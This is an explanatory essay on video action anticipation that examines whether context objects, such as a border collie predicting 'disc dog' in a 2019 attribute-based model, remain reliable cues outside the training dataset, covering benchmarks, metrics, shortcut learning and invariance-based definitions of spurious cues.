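# Context objects as cues in video action anticipation, and whether they hold outside the training dataset

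## What is action anticipation, and what does a model see before the action?

Action anticipation is the computer vision task of predicting an action in a video before it starts. Engineers want this ability in machines that must act early, such as a car that has to brake before a pedestrian steps off the kerb, or a system that reminds a cook to turn off the stove before leaving the house. The model must predict the action from footage in which it does not occur. That footage shows objects, a place, people and what those people did a moment ago, and a model trained on enough of it learns which of these tend to precede which actions. In one 2019 model, for example, a border collie in the picture raised the score for "disc dog", a sport in which a dog catches a thrown disc. A link like that may hold in the world generally or only in the videos that someone happened to collect, and good performance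 alone does not show which is the case.

Action anticipation differs from action recognition and early action recognition in how much of the action the model sees. If a person opens a fridge, a model doing action recognition sees the whole event, from the hand closing on the handle to the door swinging out and the light coming on. In early action recognition, it sees only the beginning, such as the hand on the handle and the door slightly open. In action anticipation, the video ends before the action starts, while the person is still crossing the kitchen towards the fridge and the door is shut.

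Zhong, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Action Anticipation*, make the same distinctions, based on whether all, part or none of the action is visible. Two older benchmarks, THUMOS14 (sports videos) and TVSeries (television episodes), are called anticipation benchmarks, but on both a model can get credit for naming an action that is already under way. The kitchen benchmark EPIC-KITCHENS doesn't allow this, which is why Zhong and colleagues call it strictly anticipatory.

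### The task and the anticipation gap

In *Leveraging the Present to Anticipate the Future in Videos*, Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) define action anticipation as finding a function $f$ such that $f(V_{0:t})$ predicts $y_{t+T}$. Here $V_{0:t}$ is the part of the video $V$ from time 0 to time $t$, and $y_{t+T}$ is the label of the action that starts at time $t+T$. The anticipation gap $T$ is the time between the last frame the model sees and the start of the action. If the fridge action starts at second 12 and the gap is one second, the model sees only seconds 0 to 11.

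Most models do not use everything back to second 0. The EPIC-KITCHENS rules, as Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020) set them out in *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset*, add an observation time $T_o$, so that for an action starting at $t_s$ the input is the interval

$$[\,t_s-(T+T_o),\; t_s-T\,].$$

With an observation time of four seconds, the fridge model gets seconds 7 to 11. *Anticipative Video Transformer* (2021) describes the usual convention, in which a model's designer can choose the observation time but the gap is fixed for each dataset. The methods that Lai, Toyer and colleagues (2024) list in *Human Action Anticipation* use anywhere from a single frame to 50 minutes of observed video. More footage is not always better, though. When Damen and colleagues lengthened the observation time from half a second to two seconds for three networks, two of them made poor use of the extra footage, probably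 because most of the sampled frames then came from well before the action.

The standard gap before the action is one second on EPIC-KITCHENS and half a second on EGTEA Gaze+, a smaller collection of head-camera cooking videos, according to *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation* (2026). Miech and colleagues used five seconds on the web videos of ActivityNet. *Foresight* (2026) tested how far ahead models that combine video with language can anticipate events. It stopped the video a set number of seconds before an event and scored whether the model could tell that the event was coming. For near events, the pooled score was well above a blind baseline. The score fell steadily as the gap grew and the visible cues became less useful, and by 30 seconds it had almost reached that baseline (one of the models was there by 20).

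In the benchmarks, the test video always ends exactly one gap before an annotated action, so the model only has to predict which action comes next. A model in a car would also have to predict whether any action is about to happen.

### What remains when the movement is missing

Opening a fridge and closing it differ in the direction the door moves. A recognition model sees that movement, but an anticipation model's video ends before the action starts, so it must infer the verb from other cues. For example, if the door is shut, the next action can't be closing it.

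The same reach of the hand or the same layout of objects can precede several different actions, as Wang and Xu (2026) point out in *TAP-JEPA*, an entry to this year's EPIC-KITCHENS anticipation challenge. They say this leaves a model with weak preparatory evidence, such as the distance between hand and object, what the object can be used for, and the state of the scene. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *JFAA*, the winning entry, and add the intention of the person wearing the camera. Intention is not visible, so a model can only infer it from where the person is heading, their posture, and what they have just done. A head camera shows posture only indirectly, through the hands and the movement of the view.

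Both teams show one success and one failure from the validation videos. Wang and Xu's model correctly predicted "open fridge" as the wearer moved towards the handle. It got the object right but the verb wrong when it predicted "take onion" with an onion in view and the person cut the onion instead. Chu and colleagues report the opposite error at a sink, where the model predicted "wash plate" and the person washed a cloth. These four cases were hand-picked, so they don't measure how well the models perform. In each case, the visible surroundings had narrowed the answer to a few candidates, but in the two failures they could not narrow it further.

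Miech and colleagues compared anticipation with recognition on the same EPIC-KITCHENS validation videos. Their recognition model, which saw the action itself, named it correctly in 12.1% of cases. Their direct anticipation model, which saw only video that stopped a second before the action, was correct in 6.3%. Both numbers are low partly because an answer must get both the verb and the noun right, out of some 2,500 combinations. For verbs alone, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 27.4%, and for nouns from 23.1% to 11.9%. Nouns are much harder to predict before the action, even though the objects don't vanish when the clip ends early, because a kitchen counter holds many objects and the video doesn't show which one matters until the hand arrives.

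Actions often follow a routine, so knowing the previous action helps a great deal in predicting the next one. In the same experiments, Miech and colleagues built a simple table of which action tends to follow which in the training videos, then supplied the true label of the previous action. This gave the correct next action 16.1% of the time, more often than their recogniser identified the action from video of the action itself. True labels aren't available in practice, and when the previous action came from a recogniser instead, accuracy fell to 5.1%.

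### The datasets

Four collections of video matter for what follows.

ActivityNet 200 consists of web videos covering 200 kinds of activity, such as disc dog. Researchers have mainly used it to evaluate models that locate actions within a video. Miech and colleagues adapted it to anticipation by keeping only actions with at least ten seconds of video before them, which left 9,985 for training and 4,948 for validation. Each video has a label for only one action, so a model can't learn from a sequence of earlier actions and has to rely more on the objects and the setting.

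EPIC-KITCHENS is a first-person video dataset. For the original version, 32 people in four cities in Europe and North America wore a head camera whenever they entered their own kitchen, for at least three days, and later narrated what they had done. This gave Damen and colleagues 55 hours of unscripted video and about 39,600 action segments, each labelled with a verb and a noun. They made two test sets: a "seen" set of new recordings from 28 kitchens that also appear in the training data, and an "unseen" set of all recordings from four other people, whose kitchens do not appear in the training data. The enlarged version, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, has 100 hours from 37 people in 45 kitchens. According to *Multi-Modal Temporal Convolutional Network for Anticipating Actions in Egocentric Videos* (2021), its results are reported separately for unseen participants. Since people filmed at home, a new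 participant generally means a new kitchen.

Kinetics is a large set of short web clips, each showing one action, in editions of 400, 600 and 700 action classes. It is a recognition dataset, and anticipation research uses it mainly to pretrain networks on human actions before training them on kitchen video. For Something-Something, also a recognition dataset, crowd workers filmed themselves carrying out a prescribed movement, such as pushing something from left to right, with whatever object was at hand. The labels describe the movement but don't specify the object, so knowing the object helps much less than it does in Kinetics, where a swimming pool in the frame already narrows down the likely actions.

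### How accuracy is counted

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test clips for which the model's first guess is correct. This is a harsh standard for anticipation, because several actions may be reasonable continuations of the same scene. Researchers often allow five guesses instead. Because some actions are far more common than others, they also compute the success rate for each action separately and then average over actions. The result is mean top-5 recall, as *Rolling-Unrolling LSTMs for Action Anticipation from First-Person Video* (2020) defines it.

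Suppose a test set has 100 clips of three actions, and the model chooses among hundreds of possible labels:

| Action | Clips | First guess correct | Correct label among five guesses | Top-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | 80 | 60 | 76 | 95% |
| wash cup | 15 | 3 | 9 | 60% |
| peel carrot | 5 | 0 | 1 | 20% |

Top-1 accuracy is 63% and top-5 accuracy is 86%. Mean top-5 recall is about 58%, the average of 95%, 60% and 20%, because the five carrot clips count as much as the eighty fridge clips.

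The correction matters in real data. Damen and colleagues report that in the seen kitchens of EPIC-KITCHENS, a baseline that ignores the video and always predicts the most frequent verbs reaches a top-5 verb accuracy of 69.9%. One of their trained anticipation networks reached 76.8%, and anyone who saw only that number would overestimate the network. *Streaming egocentric action anticipation* (2023) also finds that simple baselines get misleadingly high scores, and recommends the class average for that reason.

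On this measure, Chu and colleagues' winning 2026 entry scored 27.95% for complete actions on the hidden test set of EPIC-KITCHENS-100. This means that, for the average action, the model's five guesses included the right answer a little more than a quarter of the time. Zhong and colleagues list a score of 11.2% for a 2019 model.

The winning entry scored higher on unseen participants (30.90%) than overall, but this does not show that new kitchens are easier, because each score is averaged over the actions that occur in its own set of videos. Allowing five guesses also makes the task easier for a model that recognizes only the object. Given an onion, it can guess take, cut, peel, wash and put down, and it will often be counted right without identifying which of these the person is about to do.

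### Context cues, shortcuts and distribution shift

A context cue is an object, a scene or some other visible feature that is not the action itself but tends to occur with it. The fridge is a context cue for "open fridge", and the onion for "cut onion". Information outside the picture can work in the same way. Damen and colleagues tried guessing the most common action for the hour of the day, and in the unseen kitchens this was right 5.4% of the time, against 2.6% for always guessing the most common action overall. (They appear to have counted the common actions in the test videos themselves, which gives the guess an unfair advantage.)

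Using context is reasonable, since an anticipation model has little else to go on. It becomes a problem when the model learns a shortcut, which is a decision rule, based on a cue, that works on the usual test set but fails on other data because the link between cue and action does not hold there. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as a different kitchen, camera or set of eating habits. Deciding exactly when a cue is spurious takes a more careful definition, but an invented example is enough to show the problem.

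Suppose a training set contains videos from households that take milk in their coffee. When a full mug stands on the counter, the next action is "open fridge" 90% of the time. Model A learns to predict "open fridge" whenever it detects a mug. Model B uses where the person is walking and where their hand is going, and it is also right 90% of the time in these scenes. Both models score 90% on new mug scenes from the same households. In homes where people drink their coffee black, "open fridge" follows the mug only 10% of the time. Model A's accuracy drops to 10% there, while model B's stays at 90% if people approach a fridge the same way in both groups of homes.

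The first test could not distinguish the two models. Researchers usually split one collection of videos into a training part and a test part, so any regularities in the collection, including accidental ones, appear in both. A larger test set from the same households would only measure the models' shared 90% score more precisely.

The unseen kitchens of EPIC-KITCHENS are a partial remedy, since a rule that depends on one family's crockery will fail there. They cannot expose a rule that depends on something all the kitchens share, such as the same kind of head camera, one person alone in the room, or a location in one of a handful of cities. A lower score in a new kitchen also does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the person and the cooking change along with the room. In addition, 220 of the 634 action classes in the original unseen test set never occur in the training data,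 and a model could fail on those without relying on any misleading object.

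## Where does the disc dog example come from, and what does it show?

The disc dog example comes from a table near the end of the paper that Miech and colleagues presented in June 2019 at a workshop of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Their anticipation model has two halves, one of which predicts actions from named objects, places and activities. To show that a person can inspect that half and see why it predicts what it does, they listed the three names that count most in favour of each of twelve actions. The first name for disc dog is "Border collie". They call this a useful cue and add that the breed specialises in the sport.

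### How the model works

The model's output is a weighted average of two predictions:

$$f = \alpha f_{\text{pred}} + (1-\alpha) f_{\text{trans}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $f_{\text{pred}}$ is a direct predictor, and $f_{\text{trans}}$ is a "transitional" model, which first describes what is visible now and then uses that description to predict what comes next. Miech and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each dataset by trying values on validation videos.

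The direct predictor cuts the observed video into clips of, for example, 8 or 16 frames. A video network turns each clip into a long list of numbers. The model then keeps the largest value at each position in the list across all clips, and a linear layer turns the result into a score for every action. The numbers are unlabeled, so no one can tell from them whether a dog influenced the scores.

The transitional model uses 1,965 visual attributes instead. A visual attribute is a named property, such as an object or scene class, whose probability a classifier estimates. Of these attributes, 1,000 are the object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 600 are the actions of Kinetics-600, and 365 are the scene classes of Places-365. Three networks, one for each collection, score the video every half second, and the model keeps the highest score for each attribute.

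A dog that crosses the picture once therefore counts as much as a dog that stays in view, and so does a single false detection. Five seconds of video contain ten sampled moments. If a classifier had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a border collie at each moment, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report would be about 40%. The 5% is an invented figure, and real errors would not be independent.

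A linear map then takes the vector of attribute scores, $s$, to a score for each possible action:

$$g(s) = W_2(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the 1,965 scores to $r$ intermediate numbers, with $r = 256$ on ActivityNet, and $W_2$ turns these into action scores. Since nothing nonlinear happens in between, the two steps multiply out to one:

$$g(s) = W s + b, \qquad W = W_2 W_1, \qquad b = W_2 b_1 + b_2.$$

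So each action $k$ has a single weight $w_{k,i}$ for each attribute $i$. The model learns these weights from the training videos by minimizing a loss that is higher when it gives a low probability to the action that came next.

If $v_i$ is the score of attribute $i$ in a particular video, that attribute adds $w_{k,i}v_i$ to the score of action $k$. Miech and colleagues call the attribute with the largest product the top factor and treat it as the explanation of the prediction.

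### One prediction, worked through

Suppose the observed video shows a border collie trotting across a dry field beside its owner, with the disc still in the owner's bag. All the numbers below are invented, and the calculation leaves out the constants and the other 1,961 attributes.

| Attribute | Score | Weight for "disc dog" | Product | Weight for "raking leaves" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
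| Border collie | 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.40 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Training dog | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Catching or throwing frisbee | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hay | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 2.90 | | 1.15 |

The transitional model predicts disc dog, and the top factor is the border collie. The frisbee attribute also has a large weight, but it adds almost nothing because nobody has thrown anything yet. If the border collie score were zero and the other scores stayed the same, disc dog would fall to 0.50 and raking leaves to 0.85, and the prediction would change.

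Miech and colleagues also propose using the rule to diagnose mistakes, because a wrong prediction can come from a bad attribute score or a bad weight. If fog made the classifier miss the dog, the model might predict raking leaves instead of disc dog. This would be a detection failure, where the model does not recognise the cue in the new setting. If the classifier correctly found a border collie that was about to herd sheep, but the model predicted disc dog, this would be an association failure, where the model recognises the cue but it no longer predicts the same action.

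This is an advantage over a network whose internal values have no labels, but it applies only to the transitional half of the model. The direct predictor may also respond to the dog, and the final prediction combines the outputs of both.

### Results on ActivityNet

At the five-second gap used on ActivityNet, Miech and colleagues report these validation accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
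| Random guessing | 0.3% |
| Objects and scenes only, two-step map | 37.0% |
| All attributes, one-step map | 48.0% |
| Direct predictor | 51.6% |
| All attributes, two-step map | 52.8% |
| Direct predictor and all attributes combined | 54.8% |

(A uniform guess among 200 actions should be right 0.5% of the time, so the 0.3% is slightly odd, but nothing depends on it.)

The attribute model did about as well as the direct predictor, since the 1.2-point difference is only roughly 60 examples. The combined model scored highest. But if Miech and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on the same validation examples, it could hardly have scored below 52.8%, because setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the attribute model alone.

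They describe the two-step map as "low-rank" and credit the restriction with the gain from 48.0% to 52.8%. But a linear map from 1,965 attributes to 200 actions cannot have a rank above 200, so passing through 256 intermediate numbers does not restrict it. It doesn't save parameters here either, since the two matrices hold about 554,000 weights and a single matrix would hold 393,000. It would save many with the roughly 2,500 actions of EPIC-KITCHENS.

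Two linear layers in a row can still train differently from one, which may explain the extra points. If so, accuracy differed by nearly five points between two versions that could express exactly the same rules. The weights in a trained version would then depend partly on how training went, which is a reason to be careful with a list of the largest weights.

The border collie is one of the 1,365 object and scene attributes, which reach 37.0% on their own. Adding the 600 Kinetics attributes raises this by 15.8 points. The increase may not all come from movement, because a classifier for a named action can also rely on what the scene looks like. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) compared a network that received only motion with one that received only still frames. For "making a sandwich", the motion network's accuracy was so far below the still-frame network's that the ratio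 between them rounds to zero.

Some of the Kinetics attributes also name the action that the model is supposed to anticipate. Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* that the first Kinetics class names came from existing datasets, so an overlap with ActivityNet is not surprising. Their list of new classes includes "bull fighting" and "preparing salad", which are also ActivityNet actions.

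### The table of top attributes

Nine of the twelve actions in Miech and colleagues' table appear below, with a third column for any Kinetics class that names the same action.

| Action to anticipate | Top three attributes | Same action in Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Disc dog | Border collie, collie, borzoi | none |
| Making lemonade | Lemon, measuring cup, "pitch" | none |
| Applying sunscreen | Sunscreen, lotion, swimming trunks | none |
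| Drinking coffee | Hamper, coffee mug, espresso | none |
| Using parallel bars | Parallel bars, high jump, coral fungus | none |
| Playing ice hockey | Hockey arena, hockey stop, teapot | playing ice hockey |
| Camel ride | Arabian camel, crane, riding scooter | riding camel |
| Bull fighting | Ox, bulldozing, bullring | bull fighting |
| Preparing salad | Wok, head cabbage, winking | preparing salad |

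Many of these clues make sense. Someone about to make lemonade probably has lemons on the table, and "pitch" is most likely a cut-off "pitcher", the jug, which is an ImageNet class. Other clues make no sense. Teapots have nothing to do with ice hockey, and coral fungus, a branching mushroom, has nothing to do with gymnasiums. Miech and colleagues comment on the border collie, the lemon and the measuring cup but not on the teapot or the fungus.

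Such entries could come from consistent misclassification or from chance. An ImageNet classifier has to spread its probability over a fixed list of 1,000 objects, even when the frame contains none of them. If it regularly misclassifies some part of a gymnastics hall as coral fungus, the fungus score becomes a good sign of a gymnastics hall within this dataset. There are also only about 50 training examples per action and almost 2,000 attributes, so some attributes will match an action by chance. The table does not show which explanation applies to the teapot. Either could also have contributed to a sensible-looking entry such as the lemon, which readers are much less likely to question.

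The third column raises a different problem. One would expect a detector for bull fighting to be among the best predictors of bull fighting, at least when the arena is already in view. It is not in the top three, although "bulldozing" is. The same thing happens with salad, ice hockey and, allowing for the wording, camel rides. ("Riding camel" and "playing ice hockey" come from the older Kinetics-400 list, and Carreira and colleagues kept 368 of those 400 classes unchanged, so both are very probably among the 600.)

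Part of the reason may be how Miech and colleagues ranked the attributes. According to their text, they used the weights alone, although the caption refers to "activations". A weight is the amount the action's score would rise if the attribute went from absent to certain, and it doesn't measure how often or how strongly the attribute appears. An attribute that rarely scores above 0.1 needs a large weight to affect the action's score much, while one that often reaches 0.9 can add more with a small weight. In the invented example, the frisbee attribute ranked second by weight and third by contribution. The table doesn't average the products of weight and attribute score over many videos, which would be necessary to find out which attributes the model relies on in practice.

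### A breed, or just a dog?

The model may have picked out border collies because it had no direct way to represent a dog. ImageNet's *browse synsets* page lists the 1,000 object classes, which include 118 dog breeds but no general class for dogs. The list also has no class for frisbees or other throwing discs.

The Kinetics attributes partly fill this gap. A copy of the Kinetics-400 class list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes "training dog", "walking the dog", "grooming dog" and "catching or throwing frisbee", and the 600-class edition adds "bathing dog". The frisbee class also appears among the Kinetics classes in *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset* (2020), so it was almost certainly in the edition that Miech and colleagues used. Their model therefore had attributes for things people do with dogs and for throwing a disc, but no object attribute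 for the disc or the dog itself.

When shown a mongrel, an ImageNet classifier will normally divide its probability among several breeds that look somewhat similar. The linear map can add up these probabilities, so positive weights on many breeds would work as a general dog detector. The other two attributes in the disc dog row fit this reading fairly well. Miech and colleagues don't connect the borzoi, or Russian wolfhound, with the sport, but it is long-haired and long-nosed like a collie, and a classifier could easily confuse the two when the dog is running.

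However, a general dog detector would not explain why the border collie ranks first among 118 breeds. It would also raise the score of every activity that involves a dog, so it could not by itself distinguish disc dog from dog grooming. Border collies were probably common in the disc dog training videos, and the model may well have learned something about both the breed and dogs in general. The paper does not include a count of the breeds in the training videos or the weights on the other 115 breeds, either of which would help settle this.

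The answer affects how well the cue would work outside the training dataset. If the weight is specific to the breed, the model could miss a disc dog event in which every dog is a Labrador. If it is one of many weights that together represent "dog", Labradors would work nearly as well as cues, and the more likely mistake would be predicting disc dog for a dog that is about to do something else.

### What the weights can support

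Suppose that two attributes, "Border collie" and "collie", always have the same score, because the classifier cannot separate the two breeds in these videos. Their joint contribution to disc dog is then

$$w_1 v + w_2 v = (w_1 + w_2)\,v,$$

and only the sum of the weights affects any prediction. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or even 10 and −6 all give identical predictions and identical accuracy. Which pair a model ends up with depends on details of training such as its starting point.

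Real attributes are rarely identical, but many are correlated. Disc dog videos probably contain a dog, mown grass, a person standing in the open and perhaps a row of spectators. If these always appear together in the training videos, the training data cannot determine how much weight each should get, and a high weight on one does not show that it matters more than the others.

The size of a weight also means little on its own. The model chooses an action by comparing scores, so adding the same amount to the border collie weight of all 200 actions would leave every prediction unchanged. The weight favors disc dog only by as much as it is larger for disc dog than for competing actions. Miech and colleagues list names without weights, so readers can't make that comparison from the table.

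The table is good evidence for the fairly modest claim that the transitional model uses its border collie score. Raising that score while holding all the other attribute scores fixed raises the disc dog score, because the model is a linear map and the weight between the two is positive. But this is a claim about a number inside the model, and in a real video the other scores don't stay fixed. If an editor erased the dog from the footage, the "collie" and "training dog" scores would drop too.

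The table doesn't show that the model's accuracy would fall on other videos, or that the border collie would be the cause if it did. Miech and colleagues didn't remove the dog, replace it with another breed or zero out its score, and they didn't try the ActivityNet version of the model on any other dataset. They did test an attribute model on EPIC-KITCHENS, including its unseen kitchens, but they trained that model afresh on kitchen video. This isn't a criticism of their work, which aimed to improve accuracy and make predictions easier to inspect.

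### One kind of action per video

ActivityNet is an unusually favourable test for context cues because the annotations in a video normally all name the same action, which is usually what the video is about. (*Chain-of-Evidence Multimodal Reasoning for Few-shot Temporal Action Localization* (2025) describes filtering out the exceptions, videos with more than one class.) A model that recognises the topic of a lemonade video from its opening seconds can therefore correctly answer "what happens in five seconds?" without predicting whether the person will cut the lemon or fetch the sugar first.

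Miech and colleagues write that each video contains a single action annotation, which can't be literally true. The *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) lists 15,410 annotated actions in 10,024 training videos and 7,654 in 4,926 validation videos, and Miech and colleagues give the same action totals. Many videos must therefore contain the same action several times. *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors* (2018), which analyses the same dataset, reports that only about half of the dataset has a single instance per video.

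The model may therefore see the action before it has to anticipate it. For example, a dog might catch a disc at second 20 and again at second 40. When the model has to predict the second catch, its video stops at second 35, so it has already seen the first catch unless its observation window is short. The task is then closer to recognising an action and predicting that it will happen again.

Miech and colleagues kept 4,948 validation actions from at most 4,926 videos, so at least 22 of those actions must follow an earlier instance in the same video. Such repeats could make up as much as 55% of the test, if all 2,728 of the 7,654 validation actions that are not the first in their video were kept. The true share is probably well above the minimum, because a repeat is more likely than a first instance to have the required ten seconds of video before it. The paper does not give the length of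 the observation window for ActivityNet, so it is unknown how many repeats had the earlier instance inside that window.

Repeated actions would help explain why the Kinetics attributes add so much to objects and scenes, because a detector for "playing ice hockey" is most useful when somebody is already playing. But they would also make it harder to explain why same-action attributes are missing from the table.

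Even without repeats, the footage around an ActivityNet action reveals a lot about it. *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors* reports a user study in which only 6.9% of the actions had no temporal context before or after them.

Miech and colleagues' kitchen results show how much easier this makes the task. On EPIC-KITCHENS, even with the shorter gap, the attribute model lost the small lead it had on ActivityNet, naming only 4.6% of actions correctly against the direct predictor's 6.3%. Some of the drop from 52.8% comes from the much longer list of possible actions, but the attributes are also less informative in a kitchen, where the same objects stay in view from one action to the next.

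No later study appears to have tested this model, or the border collie cue, on other video. In their 2023 survey, Zhong and colleagues describe a related version that predicts the next action from recognised actions instead of attributes. They repeat the point that its linear weights show importance. *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation* also uses earlier predicted actions to predict the next one, partly because visual clutter can mislead a model that attends to everything in the frame.

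## When is a context object a sound clue, and when is it spurious?

Disc dog requires a dog and a disc, because nobody would give a video that label without them. It doesn't require a border collie, though the breed may be common in the sport. It doesn't require a particular camera or venue either, but these could still predict the label in a dataset, for example if many of the disc dog videos came from one competition with the same banner behind the dogs.

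The banner would reflect how somebody collected the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical classifier that relied on a similar by-product of data collection. It detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

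Video datasets probably also contain traces of how they were collected. *ActivityNet* (2015) describes a dataset of online videos annotated by crowd workers. For Kinetics, Carreira and colleagues searched YouTube for candidate videos by class name. Searching for "disc dog" would probably find more videos of competitions than of families in a park, since most families would call it playing frisbee with the dog.

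Training doesn't separate sound clues from spurious ones, because a model can improve its predictions with any feature that makes a label more likely in the training videos, whatever the reason. A model that used only the objects an action requires could still fail outside the training dataset. Every disc dog video has a dog in it, so $P(\text{dog}\mid\text{disc dog})=1$ everywhere. But to predict the action from the object, the model has to estimate $P(\text{disc dog}\mid\text{dog})$, which may be substantial in a sports dataset and is close to zero in a park full of people walking their dogs.

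What does carry over from place to place is the reverse inference. If there is no dog, the next action is not disc dog, in any dataset or park. (In practice the dog may be just outside the frame five seconds before the catch, so even this rule needs some care.)

### Stable and unstable cues

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their position. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", because shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all solved the original task, and nothing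 in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer.

Somebody therefore has to specify where a rule should work before anyone can call it a shortcut. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, do this by dividing data into environments, such as locations, times or measuring conditions. Informally, they call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, give a formal version. Applied to a cue $C$, a next action $A$ and a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, it makes the cue stable if

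$$P(A \mid C, E=e) = P(A \mid C, E=e') \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E},$$

and unstable otherwise. A spurious cue is one that predicts the action in the training data but is unstable across the environments in which the model is meant to work.

The same cue can therefore be sound for one purpose and spurious for another. A dog's breed may be reliable for a model that only indexes recordings from a single disc dog league, but not for one that monitors a public park. Requiring a cue to be stable across all conceivable environments doesn't help, because hardly any cue would qualify. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, mention an environment where someone has switched off the Sun. A sound clue also has to be informative, since a cue can be stable but useless, like a coin toss.

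*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) defines spurious features more loosely, as those that co-occur with the object to be recognised and that the classifier picks up. This works for photographs, where one can ask whether the model relied on the cow or the grass. In anticipation, the input video ends before the action begins, so every cue the model uses would count as spurious, including a hand moving towards the fridge.

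The formal definition is hard to apply when the training environments resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues describe an example in which green pastures appear in 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another. Suppose that 10% of camel pictures are green in both countries and that the two animals are equally common. A green background means "cow" 89% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. The cue is unstable, but detecting the difference would take a great many pictures. Researchers commonly shuffle such collections together before splitting them into training and test sets, which removes even this evidence. EPIC-KITCHENS records whose kitchen each video comes from, so researchers can treat the kitchens as environments.

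Peters and colleagues turned the idea into a search called invariant causal prediction, which looks for a subset of the measured variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so the 1,965 attributes that Miech and colleagues used would give about $10^{591}$ of them. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead trains a model to represent its input so that a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee that this carries over to new environments applies to linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

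Both methods rest on a link between stability and causation. In one example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a quantity $Y$ equals its cause $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus a little more noise:

$$X_1 \to Y \to X_2.$$

$X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, with a mean squared error of 10 or 20. The best coefficient for $X_2$ changes from 0.95 to 0.98, so the relationship is unstable, but the error is just under 1. A model trained only for accuracy will rely on $X_2$, and will fail badly if something else starts to determine $X_2$.

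A breed may resemble $X_2$ more than $X_1$, because people often choose a dog with a sport in mind. *Internet Survey Evaluation of Demographic Risk Factors for Injury in Canine Agility* (Sundby, Pechette Markley and colleagues, 2022) surveyed handlers in agility, a sport in which dogs run an obstacle course, and found that 71% of the dogs had been acquired with agility in mind. If disc dog owners choose dogs the same way, the plan to do the sport partly determines the breed, and a change in which breeds are fashionable could weaken the link between breed and sport even if the sport stayed the same.

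### The border collie by Bayes' rule

How much a border collie says about the next action depends on what else people do with border collies. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{disc dog}\mid\text{collie})=\frac{P(\text{collie}\mid\text{disc dog})\,P(\text{disc dog})}{\sum_a P(\text{collie}\mid a)\,P(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions under consideration. Assume that a border collie appears in 50% of disc dog videos and in 5% each of dog-walking and dog-grooming videos. If the three actions are equally common, their frequencies cancel and the answer is $0.50/0.60$, or 83%. The presence of a dog says nothing here, because all three actions involve one. The breed, which none of them requires, is much more informative.

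ActivityNet has four dog activities because it lists "bathing dog" and "grooming dog" as separate classes, but the calculation treats those two as one. Counting bathing separately, also at 5%, would lower the 83% to 77%.

ActivityNet has no class for agility or for flyball, a relay race in which each dog jumps four hurdles, fetches a ball from a spring-loaded box and runs back. In a survey by Sundby and colleagues, 934 of 4,197 agility dogs (22.3%) were border collies. In *Internet Survey of Participant Demographics and Risk Factors for Injury in Flyball*, by Montalbano, Gamble and colleagues (2019), 104 of 375 flyball dogs (27.7%) were border collies. (One of the paper's tables adds up to 98, which would barely change the result.) If these shares also hold for videos and both sports are as common as the other activities, the probability of disc dog given a collie falls to $0.50/1.10$, or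 45%.

In most places, though, people walk their dogs far more often than they enter them in competitions. If dog-walking is 100 times as common as each of the other four activities, the probability falls to $0.50/6.05$, or 8%, and the best guess on seeing a border collie becomes dog-walking, at 83%.

| Setting | Disc dog, before seeing the collie | Disc dog, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Three equally common activities | 33% | 83% |
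| Agility and flyball added, all equally common | 20% | 45% |
| The same five, with dog-walking 100 times as common | 1% | 8% |
| The first three, but collies in only 5% of disc dog videos | 33% | 33% |

Only the breed shares for agility and flyball come from surveys. The 50%, the 5% and all the activity frequencies are assumptions. The 50% strongly affects the result. If border collies appeared in only 20% of disc dog videos, the 45% in the second row would be 25%.

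The surveyed shares are also uncertain. *Risk Factors for Injury in Border Collies Competing in Agility Competitions* (Pechette Markley, Shoben and Kieves, 2024) reports that border collies made up 16% to 22% of the dogs in agility surveys, but only about 15% of those with a qualifying run at American Kennel Club events in 2022. Using 15% would raise the 45% only to 48%.

A bigger problem is that the surveys count individual dogs, while a video can show several. A flyball race has two teams of four. If all eight dogs come into view and each independently has a 27.7% chance of being a border collie, at least one collie appears in about 93% of races. Using that figure lowers the 45% to 29%. Real teams aren't random samples of dogs, but the chance that any collie appears is the relevant one for Miech and colleagues' model, which keeps only the highest score for each attribute.

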